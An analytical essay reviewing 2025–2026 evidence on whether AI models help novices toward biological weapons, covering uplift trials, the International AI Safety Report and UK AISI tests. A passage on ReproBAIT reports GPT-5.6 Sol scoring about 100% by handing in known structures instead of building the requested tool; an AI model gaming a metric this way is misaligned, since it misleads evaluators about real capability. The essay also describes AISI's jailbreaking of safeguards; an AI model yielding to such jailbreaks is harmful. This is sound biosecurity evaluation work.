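The bomb-maker is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work from text, but weak evidence about AI, because he used the internet of 2011. If written instructions are enough, some attackers may not need a chatbot, and the marginal risk from AI could be smaller than Brent and McKelvey suggest. They would presumably reply that few people are as persistent as he was, and that a patient assistant reduces the persistence needed. Questioning a model cannot settle this, since no novice followed the instructions in a laboratory and nobody compared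 them with what a search would have found. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a largely sympathetic commentary, still holds that a person's ability at the laboratory bench is what counts.

Skeptics base their case on those physical steps. Peppin and colleagues, whose review appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025, looked for a convincing account of how AI would lead to an attack and a sound way to test it, and found neither. Ho and Berg also argued that written tests don't measure the laboratory skills that come only from practice, and that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which virologists describe as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed".

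Ho and Berg find these objections reasonable but not decisive, because many people already have access to laboratories and expert discussions of synthetic viruses do not treat manual skill as the main obstacle. Bengio adds in the update that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, and AI systems that plan research may spread skills that once acted as barriers. He also writes that people remain essential for running the experiments.

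OpenAI's testing of ChatGPT Agent produced evidence for both sides. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. They thought it could significantly help users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made errors that could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The experts were most worried about resourceful, persistent novices.

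By October 2025, the only laboratory evidence on whether a chatbot helps with practical work was a 2024 pilot with eight people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how they carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. That strong performance supports Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many assume, but the pilot doesn't support their claim that AI adds to the risk. It was too small, and its procedures too easy, to settle either point.

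## The 2026 report: "mixed" evidence and the trials that followed

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report was published in February 2026. Its section on biological and chemical risks makes three statements about how much AI helps people develop weapons. According to the Key Information, "substantial uncertainty remains" about what AI's scores on knowledge tests mean for risk in practice. A heading in the body text describes the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed". Near the end, under "Updates", Bengio and colleagues write that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI systems can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", though larger studies are needed to confirm this.

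The works they cite explain part of the difference.

| Statement | Works cited | What those works contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial uncertainty" about overall risk | Peppin and colleagues, and two works from 2014 on weapons programmes and tacit knowledge | A review of AI studies, and research on barriers from before chatbots existed |
| Evidence of uplift is "mixed" | Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, RAND's exercise, OpenAI's GPT-4 trial | One clear gain, and two comparisons with no significant effect |
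| "Substantially more" help than the internet | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o1 card, the Virology Capabilities Test | One trial with people, and two comparisons of a model with experts |

The Updates paragraph goes furthest beyond its sources. It refers to more than one controlled study, but only Anthropic's compared people who had a model with people who had the internet. OpenAI's card and the virology test did not measure uplift. OpenAI also published the o1 card in December 2024, a month before the previous edition, so it is odd to list it among the developments since then.

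All three statements can still be true, because they are about different things. A model could improve people's written plans a great deal, help them much less in a laboratory, and leave everyone unsure whether an attack had become more likely. But the "mixed" heading and the Updates paragraph both summarise the research on uplift, and they differ mainly because the paragraph under the heading covers the RAND and OpenAI trials and the Updates paragraph leaves them out. Readers will accept "substantially more" if they think those two trials no longer count, and will otherwise prefer "mixed".

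Bengio and colleagues also report in the same section that some experts think AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than internet access alone does, citing a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote that report, was in the writing group for the 2026 report. So were Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani, who had signed the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues. Since the writing group included both camps, it is not surprising that the section contains both conclusions.

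The executive summary includes none of this, so someone who reads only the summary won't learn that anyone has run a controlled trial. Its paragraph on biology covers what AI systems can explain, the safeguards companies added in 2025, and the difficulty of judging how far material barriers still hold attackers back. Yet that paragraph appears under a heading about growing "real-world evidence" for several risks.

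### Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4

Both the "mixed" heading and the Updates paragraph depend on one experiment, which Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed and could use its research tools and extended reasoning mode. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquisition.

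| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

This effect is much larger than RAND or OpenAI had found. It also grew with the strength of the model. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested a few months earlier, gave a 1.53-fold uplift on the same updated rubric.

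The multiple is less precise than it looks. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 points for both the 25% and the 63%. If that margin describes how much individuals differed, the two groups are too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation. If it describes uncertainty about the averages, a control average of 38% would make the uplift about 1.7 times, and one of 12% would make it more than 5 times. The difference of 38 points is a better summary than the ratio, because dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unstable result.

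Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Because the control group scored 25%, the trial could not have shown significant additional risk by this definition, however good the model was. If everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4 times and, if "raw" means the difference between the scores, the raw uplift would have been 0.75. The actual uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it close enough to the limit that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger protections.

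Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that Deloitte classed as a critical failure. Anthropic later reported that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such errors. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues leave out the scores, group sizes and critical failures, and write only that the systems provided "substantial assistance".

The same system card contains less alarming results, which the report doesn't mention either. Deloitte staff who questioned Claude Opus 4 over three days thought it substantially increased risk in some parts of the acquisition process, but it made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. A bioengineering expert spent two days testing whether it could help specialists design new threats, and concluded that it was unlikely to help them enough to be a substantial concern.

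### Whether a written plan is "real-world" uplift

Bengio and colleagues call Anthropic's trial a "real-world uplift study", but its participants wrote documents and did not acquire anything. Anthropic described text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

The report's glossary allows an uplift study to use any task, which helps explain why the report calls Anthropic's trial "real-world". The term seems to mean that people took part, whereas a benchmark tests only a model. But a policymaker who reads that evidence of "real-world uplift" is mixed will probably take it to mean uplift in making something. Three sentences after applying the term to Anthropic's trial, Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for an industry-funded study that did take place in a laboratory.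 "Controlled planning exercise" would have described Anthropic's trial better.

The body text also cites the trial for the claim that AI lets novices find and understand relevant information "faster" than internet searches do. Anthropic reported scores for the quality of the plans, and all participants had the same two days, so the scores don't show whether anyone worked faster.

### Why the earlier trials counted for less

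The 2026 report gives three reasons to discount the RAND and OpenAI results: the participants may not have been representative, the samples were small, and the models have become outdated. It cites Peppin and colleagues here, which is a little awkward because they had used the same two trials as evidence that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk.

The objection about sample size applies even more strongly to Anthropic's trial, which had 8 to 10 people per group, while OpenAI's had 100 people in all and RAND's had 15 teams. It is still reasonable to treat the results differently, because luck rarely produces a very large effect, even in a small trial. However, small trials that do find an effect tend to exaggerate its size. Small samples are therefore a good reason to distrust both RAND's null result and Anthropic's exact figure of 2.53.

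It is also unknown how the participants in these trials compare with people who would attempt an attack. OpenAI's students were older and better educated than planned, RAND's participants were researchers playing a role, and Anthropic's were contractors.

The use of outdated models is the strongest of the three reasons. The rise from 1.53 to 2.53 times within a few months, on the same task and rubric, is direct evidence that the choice of model matters. Anthropic made this argument about RAND's exercise, noting that the best models of mid-2025 were far better than those of late 2023. But RAND had also left the chatbots' safeguards in place, while Anthropic removed them, so some of the gap between the two findings may come from refusals. No one has separated the two causes by giving RAND's task to people with a newer model, or Anthropic's task to people with an old one.

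The positive result comes from one company's tests of its own products. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covers, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since OpenAI ran one with GPT-4 in 2024, the comparison presumably concerns newer models. So in mid-2025 there was no second trial of this kind to check Anthropic's against.

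### Why such studies are rare

In a box on the difficulties of assessment, Bengio and colleagues again discuss the treaties and classified data mentioned in the 2025 report. They warn that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons work, or who publish the results, could inadvertently break national security laws. Such research could also create an information hazard, meaning information that may do harm simply because it is available. For example, a paper showing exactly where a chatbot helped an attacker most would be useful to both policymakers and attackers.

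Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks instead, but such trials were also rare, probably because of their cost. Bengio and colleagues describe comprehensive studies as rare, expensive, and legally and ethically constrained.

They list other gaps. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, although the section covers both. Most evaluations test one tool at a time, while a real user could combine several, so it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables novices. On this debate, Bengio and colleagues cite an article from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

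### What changed from the 2025 edition

| Subject | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | "Growing evidence" that AI lowers barriers for novices and experts | AI can provide detailed information relevant to weapons |
| Main evidence on chatbots | Biologists preferred o1's written answers to those of experts | A high score in virology troubleshooting, and Anthropic's trial |
| Company decisions | OpenAI's "medium" rating | Precautionary safeguards at three companies |
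| Biological AI tools | Faster progress in predicting and designing proteins | Counts of tools, their potential for misuse and their safeguards |
| Ease of using those tools | Linking them to a chatbot took technical knowledge | Chat interfaces let less skilled people operate some of them |
| AI in research | Mostly single tools | "Co-scientists" that review papers, propose hypotheses and plan experiments |

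The opening claim became more modest. The earlier wording, "growing evidence" that barriers were falling, described an effect on people, while the new wording describes what a model can produce. A few paragraphs later, Bengio and colleagues still write that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm", but they cite no source for that sentence.

The figures on biological AI tools are new. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools was both. The 61.5% is probably less precise than it looks, because 8 tools out of 13 would give the same figure. According to Bengio and colleagues, the "high" rating was based on accessibility as well as dangerous capabilities, so many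 of the tools that received it were likely to be open.

Another study, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. This is a fair measure of how little attention developers pay to misuse. It is a much weaker measure of danger, because the figure covers all kinds of tools, including harmless ones that need no safeguards.

The most striking result is a virus researchers designed with a biological foundation model, a large model trained on genetic sequences. Bengio and colleagues call it the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome, and note that the virus infects bacteria, not people. They also report that AI-generated designs often fail when someone makes them, and that little research exists on how much chat interfaces help untrained people. The 2025 edition described many of the tools as too complex for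 novices. The 2026 edition no longer relies on that description, but Bengio and colleagues call the effect on overall risk unclear, particularly for novices.

### The laboratory trial

The 2026 report mentions that the Frontier Model Forum had funded a study of novices and had not yet released the results. The results came out the same month. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial with 153 people that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests in 2024, was one of the paper's two senior authors. The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial and each had a representative on its advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

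The study went ahead despite the obstacles described in the 2026 report's box. The researchers chose harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and an ethics review board approved the protocol. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security then judged whether publishing the results was safe.

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous content. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's devices and network. Everyone had four hours of training in using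 language models before learning which group they were in.

They then worked for 39 sessions of four hours each. Nobody showed them how to use the equipment or gave them a procedure. They received a list of goals and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The five tasks included accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

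The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Models that outscore specialists on written tests did not help more novices finish all three tasks.

The details are more favourable to AI. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, just over the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5% (p = 0.025). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a benefit, and allowing for harm as well would roughly double both p-values. Hong and colleagues' statement in their discussion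 that AI "did improve" performance in this task is therefore a little strong.

They also combined all the tasks in a single statistical model, designed after the main analysis proved uninformative. Under this model, AI made success on a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, and the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

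### How much the laboratory result can rule out

The trial was much larger than any before it, but too few people succeeded for it to measure the effect well. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. The actual rate was about 6%, so the trial lost most of its ability to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

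As in 2024, "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference" here, but the result does make very large effects unlikely. It also shows that the specialists were wrong both about what beginners could do, which they overestimated, and about AI, which they expected to more than double the success rate. Official reports have relied on expert judgement since the UK paper of 2023, and this was the first good chance to check such judgements against how people perform in a laboratory.

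The evidence on tacit knowledge is also uneven. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill that newcomers usually pick up from a mentor. This fits the surprisingly good performance in Anthropic's eight-person pilot and supports Brent and McKelvey's view that amateurs can learn a good deal from text. But over 90% of both groups failed the central tasks taken together.

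The chat logs and surveys help explain why AI did not do more. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. For that task, people with AI submitted their first requests for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

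People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models may have been able to help more than these novices managed to get them to, in which case the trial underestimates what a more practised user could achieve. Hong and colleagues accept this and warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. They also left out two stages an attacker would face, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and tested the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

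### Novices working on a computer

A second study from the same month points the other way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm. The study used eight tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants in the AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Claude Opus 4.

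Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight tests. On the virology test, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts using the internet. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% for novices with AI, 10.4% for novices without it and 31.0% for experts. Experts outscored novices with AI on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

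Zhang and colleagues report that novices were "4.16× more accurate" with AI. That figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. This is still a big gain, but the novices answered most questions wrong even with AI.

The design has several weaknesses. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered all the short-answer tests, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, took the longer tasks. Some in both groups had experience evaluating language models, which most beginners lack. The novices' wins over the experts were not on equal terms, because the novices had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants found questions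 from two public tests posted online, and the researchers cut one of those tests short.

The exception among the eight tests is the one that looks most like planning a real project. In this long virology design problem, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. All of them had received the published paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to offer because participants only had to read the paper, not search for information. If they are right, AI helps novices most by finding the right source, and much less once they have it. The result is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

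AI models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, about twice what novices with AI scored. Righetti had worried in 2024 that testing a model by itself would underestimate what a person could do with it. On most of these tests, testing the model alone instead overestimated what novices could do, because they failed to use correct answers that a model could have given them. Companies that rely on knowledge tests may therefore overestimate how much AI helps novices.

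According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the main text, the same 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because someone who ran into a refusal may not have written about it.

### What is left of "mixed"

| Study | People | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
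| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Written acquisition plan | 25% average score | 63% average score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | About 5% correct | Just over 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Harmless laboratory work | 6.6% finished the central tasks | 5.2% finished the central tasks |

All three studies compared mid-2025 models with the internet. The models had no safeguards, weak ones, or ones that did little to get in the way. AI helped people considerably when they had to produce a document or an answer, but had little measurable effect on whether they completed laboratory tasks.

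"Mixed" was a reasonable word in February 2026, when it covered one positive trial and two older ones that found no effect. It is still accurate overall, but it doesn't make clear that the results differ by task, and it could equally describe studies that contradict each other about the same task. The Updates paragraph has held up better for information and planning than for anything else. Bengio and colleagues wrote that larger studies were needed to confirm its claim of substantial help. The larger study of written problems confirmed it. The larger study of laboratory work did not, although it couldn't exclude a moderate benefit.

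Neither new study resolves the "substantial uncertainty" about overall risk. Hong and colleagues tested no one who already had laboratory skills, the group OpenAI's own testers had expected to gain the most from ChatGPT Agent. Someone who lacks only information could benefit from AI much more than a beginner who also cannot handle the equipment.

### Later models and the United Nations panel

Both trials appeared too late for the 2026 report, which covers research published before December 2025. The Key Updates published between editions can cover such results.

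The United Nations has also set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues say their work complements the panel's, which they describe as covering broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. They narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, keeping biological weapons but dropping bias, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered. Given this division of labour, the International AI Safety Report is the more natural place for a detailed assessment of uplift, although the UN panel could also make one.

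The larger problem with all of this evidence is its age. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released much stronger models than any these volunteers used. Hong and colleagues expected newer systems to make fewer of the mistakes about DNA sequences and laboratory procedures that had held their participants back, and expected novices to get better at using them. The low completion rate they measured is therefore better evidence about novices using the chatbots of summer 2025 than about novices using those of late 2026.

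## The UK AI Security Institute's own measurements

The International AI Safety Report summarises only existing research. AISI, which hosts the report's secretariat, has run its own tests since November 2023. AI companies give AISI access to their models, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version, so it can ask successive models the same questions and track how the scores change. According to a 2026 AISI job advertisement, the institute's chemistry and biology team includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists.

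AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of trends across its tests. It draws on work with more than 30 systems and has a chapter on chemistry and biology. Jonas Sandbrink, who in 2023 had called it an open question whether chatbots taught better than search engines, contributed to the report. The charts track the best score over time but don't name any models, because AISI wanted to show trends rather than compare developers.

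### Models against specialists

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover experiment design, the output of computational tools, laboratory technique and general knowledge. Both models and specialists answered them. AISI also wrote questions that include a photograph, and longer tasks in which a model must write laboratory instructions.

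| Test | Level to beat | First model to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Specialists' 38% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | Specialists' 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions | Specialists' 44% (biology) and 38% (chemistry) | Mid-2024 |
| Written laboratory protocols | 5 out of 10 for feasibility | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | Specialists' 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

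The executive summary gives the models' lead over the specialists in relative terms, which are easy to mistake for percentage points. Models exceed the specialists "by up to 60%" on open-ended questions and are "up to 90% better" at troubleshooting. The specialists scored 38% in biology and 44% in troubleshooting, so these leads correspond to model scores of about 61% and 84%. These are large gains, especially as the best models of 2022 did much worse than the specialists. The two findings overlap, because the troubleshooting questions are a subset of the same question sets.

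The specialists were PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", which AISI says could include people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. People who work in policy are probably worse at fixing a failed experiment than people who work in a laboratory. AISI doesn't say how many of the specialists had policy rather than laboratory backgrounds, so it is unclear how much this lowered the baseline.

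Language models also graded the answers. OpenAI had the same problem with its o1 tests, where a model graded answers that included its own. AISI says that checking its automatic graders "remains a significant focus", and in July 2025 it published a statistical method for assessing them.

The photograph test comes closest to measuring the help a beginner would need. AISI based the questions on problems a novice would meet while following a protocol, such as contamination or a puzzling instrument reading, and worded them as a novice would. The 2024 interim report noted that experts expected models able to interpret images to be better at troubleshooting, but nobody had tested this at the time. AISI's result supports that expectation. But it may matter less in practice, because 40% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial never uploaded a photograph of their work.

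### Written protocols

AISI asked models to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for dual-use procedures, and two grading models scored them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing, so the procedure could not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They do so within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours.

AISI then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. This goes further than OpenAI's o1 comparison, in which biologists judged how easy instructions were to carry out only by reading them. The Trends Report does not state how many protocols AISI tested, how many worked, or who did the work. If trained scientists did it, the tests show that the instructions were sound but not that a beginner could follow them.

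On its milestones page, AISI says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols. The accompanying chart covers three tasks, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, but the text does not give the size of the lead.

AISI also tested AI agents, which can search the web and use specialist software, on designing plasmids. These are rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The agents could find the right DNA sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless calls AI-assisted plasmid design "a major shift in capabilities" that might cut the work from weeks to days. The chapter contains no timings to support this estimate. It might be right for a biologist who can correct the agent's mistakes, but it is a poor guide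 to how long the work would take someone who can't.

### Novices with and without AI

In a controlled comparison described in the chapter, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus (producing it from genetic material) with either a frontier model or only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The figure is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that people with AI were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the ratio implies that about 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times the rate. If half of the internet group succeeded, it implies about 82% of the AI group did, less than twice the rate. AISI did not publish either group's success rate, so readers can't work out which example is closer to the actual result.

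Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* presented an increase in odds as an increase in likelihood, reporting that AI made it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert could write a feasible protocol. The two figures would be close only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded. The article also said that AISI had tested this capability in a real laboratory, but the novices only wrote documents. AISI separately tried out selected protocols to validate its scoring.

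AISI did not publish the size of the study. If the reported confidence interval is a standard 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, each group must have had at least about 130 protocols. That would make the study much larger than Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, although one person may have written several protocols.

The result also fits later work by Zhang and colleagues, who reported that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The tasks differed, so the closeness of the two figures means little, but both studies found large gains on written work.

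AISI reports much less about practical work. It says internal studies found that novices helped by a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on work with samples and equipment), and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The chapter doesn't name the tasks or give the number of participants, the success rate, or any result for people without AI.

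"Can succeed" is a very weak claim. It would be true of the trial by Hong and colleagues, where a few people completed the central tasks with AI and a few did so without it. The link between use and success also does not show that the model helped, because keener or more careful people may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells.

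That trial and AISI's study of written protocols both concerned the recovery of a virus. AI greatly improved the protocols that novices wrote, but in the trial it made no significant difference to how many finished the laboratory tasks. One reason may be that the novices in the laboratory often had bad instructions. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Newer models did better, so part of the barrier that the trial measured may already have gone. How much of that barrier was lack of skill will stay uncertain until someone repeats the trial with current models.

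### What AISI claims about risk

AISI cautions that its report is not a forecast and that its tests leave out some of the factors that determine real-world impact. Results from controlled tasks may not carry over to settings where cost, delays and integration matter. None of these warnings is specific to biological weapons. The chapter does not discuss how hard it is to get materials, produce an agent at scale or release it, which were central to the UK government's reasoning in 2023.

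AISI warns that it may also underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train them further, does not always build special software around them, and does not give them as much computing time as they could use. In 2026 it reported that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable AI agents appeared to be.

The risk also depends on safeguards, which AISI tests by looking for jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. But finding them is getting harder for some systems. Between two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers to biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It adds that getting an answer may not indicate risk, since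 the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

From this evidence, AISI concludes that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". The conclusion is reasonable for barriers of knowledge and planning, but the only published evidence on hands-on skill is the two sentences about internal studies.

### What AISI withholds

AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks and its methods for them to prevent misuse, so readers cannot see the questions or judge whether the marking was fair. Keeping the questions private also makes it less likely that a model has met them in its training data. AISI shares fuller results with a smaller audience. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that AISI's chemistry and biology team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments.

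These are good reasons for keeping the tasks secret, but they don't explain why AISI left out the number of volunteers or the success rate in each group, which would be of little use to an attacker. Hong and colleagues published both after specialists judged this safe. They also described their trial as the largest "public" one of its kind, so there may be larger unpublished ones. In the same month as AISI's report, Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, published a pilot called *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a marker peptide, using either a reasoning model or only the internet. The paper includes the task and how success was checked.

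Published criticism of biosecurity tests also applies to AISI's question sets. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner formerly worked at Signature Science, the company whose experts tested o1 for OpenAI. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, describes a considerable gap between what tests on a computer had suggested and what models achieved in the laboratory. AISI's laboratory studies could answer the criticism if it published them.

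### Two months before the 2026 report

AISI's report describes barriers as "eroding", which is close to the "growing evidence" of falling barriers in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The February 2026 edition, which followed AISI's report, was less confident, dropping the "growing evidence" opening and calling the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed".

The 2026 report does not cite AISI's study of protocols for its statements about uplift, probably because AISI announced its findings on 18 December 2025, after the report's cutoff. Anthropic's trial was the only controlled study behind the report's claim that AI gives substantially more help than the internet. AISI's study would have been a second, and probably a larger one. The report would still have called the evidence "mixed", because AISI's study also measured what people could write.

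Although AISI hosts the secretariat, the two reports differ in wording, which suggests that the institute did not impose its own view on the writers.

Another part of the UK government, the Cabinet Office, later used weaker wording than AISI. Its October 2026 announcement, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, stated that increasingly capable AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity", whereas AISI had used the phrase "are eroding". The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement cites no evidence for its statement about barriers, and nothing published in the meantime explains the change. The difference may simply be that a press notice describing both benefits and risks uses milder language.

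### The studies of October 2026

During 2026, AISI published hacking test results for named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it published no such results for biology. Its two new publications on biology, both from October, are about biological AI tools and how well developers can protect them.

Some developers keep a tool's code private so that fewer people can misuse it. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), AISI and SecureBio tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools from a published description. The agents received the original tool's training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper about it. They had no internet access and worked for up to 12 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers expressed the new tool's score on one measure as a percentage of the original's.

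They chose three tools:

- For a private tool that designs molecules, all four AI models that took part roughly matched the original, with average scores between 99% and 102%.
- For ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given structure, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and the other three models averaged between 77% and 92%.
- For RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures and was the most complex of the three, no agent clearly succeeded. Claude Opus 5 averaged 23%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but only because it had handed in a collection of known structures instead of building a tool.

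An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average. An agent that scored above 100% did not necessarily build a better tool, because it had worked to raise that one number. ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 are public, so the models may have seen their code in training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that the models remembered some of it. The private tool is therefore a cleaner test, but it was also the simplest, and the measure left little room to distinguish a good copy from an excellent one.

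The results weaken the assumption that a tool is out of reach if its code is private. Open tools are still more accessible, as Bengio and colleagues had judged, but a detailed paper may now reveal part of what a developer has withheld. The agents had the training data ready to use, so a developer who also kept the data private would be better protected than these figures suggest.

The other study tested a safeguard for tools that anyone can download: leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In December 2025, AISI had described early evidence for this method in AI models generally, but said it was unclear how targeted and effective it could be. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of different sizes without viral proteins. The models became meaningfully worse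 at tasks involving viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, and largely kept their other abilities. The effect was stronger in larger models.

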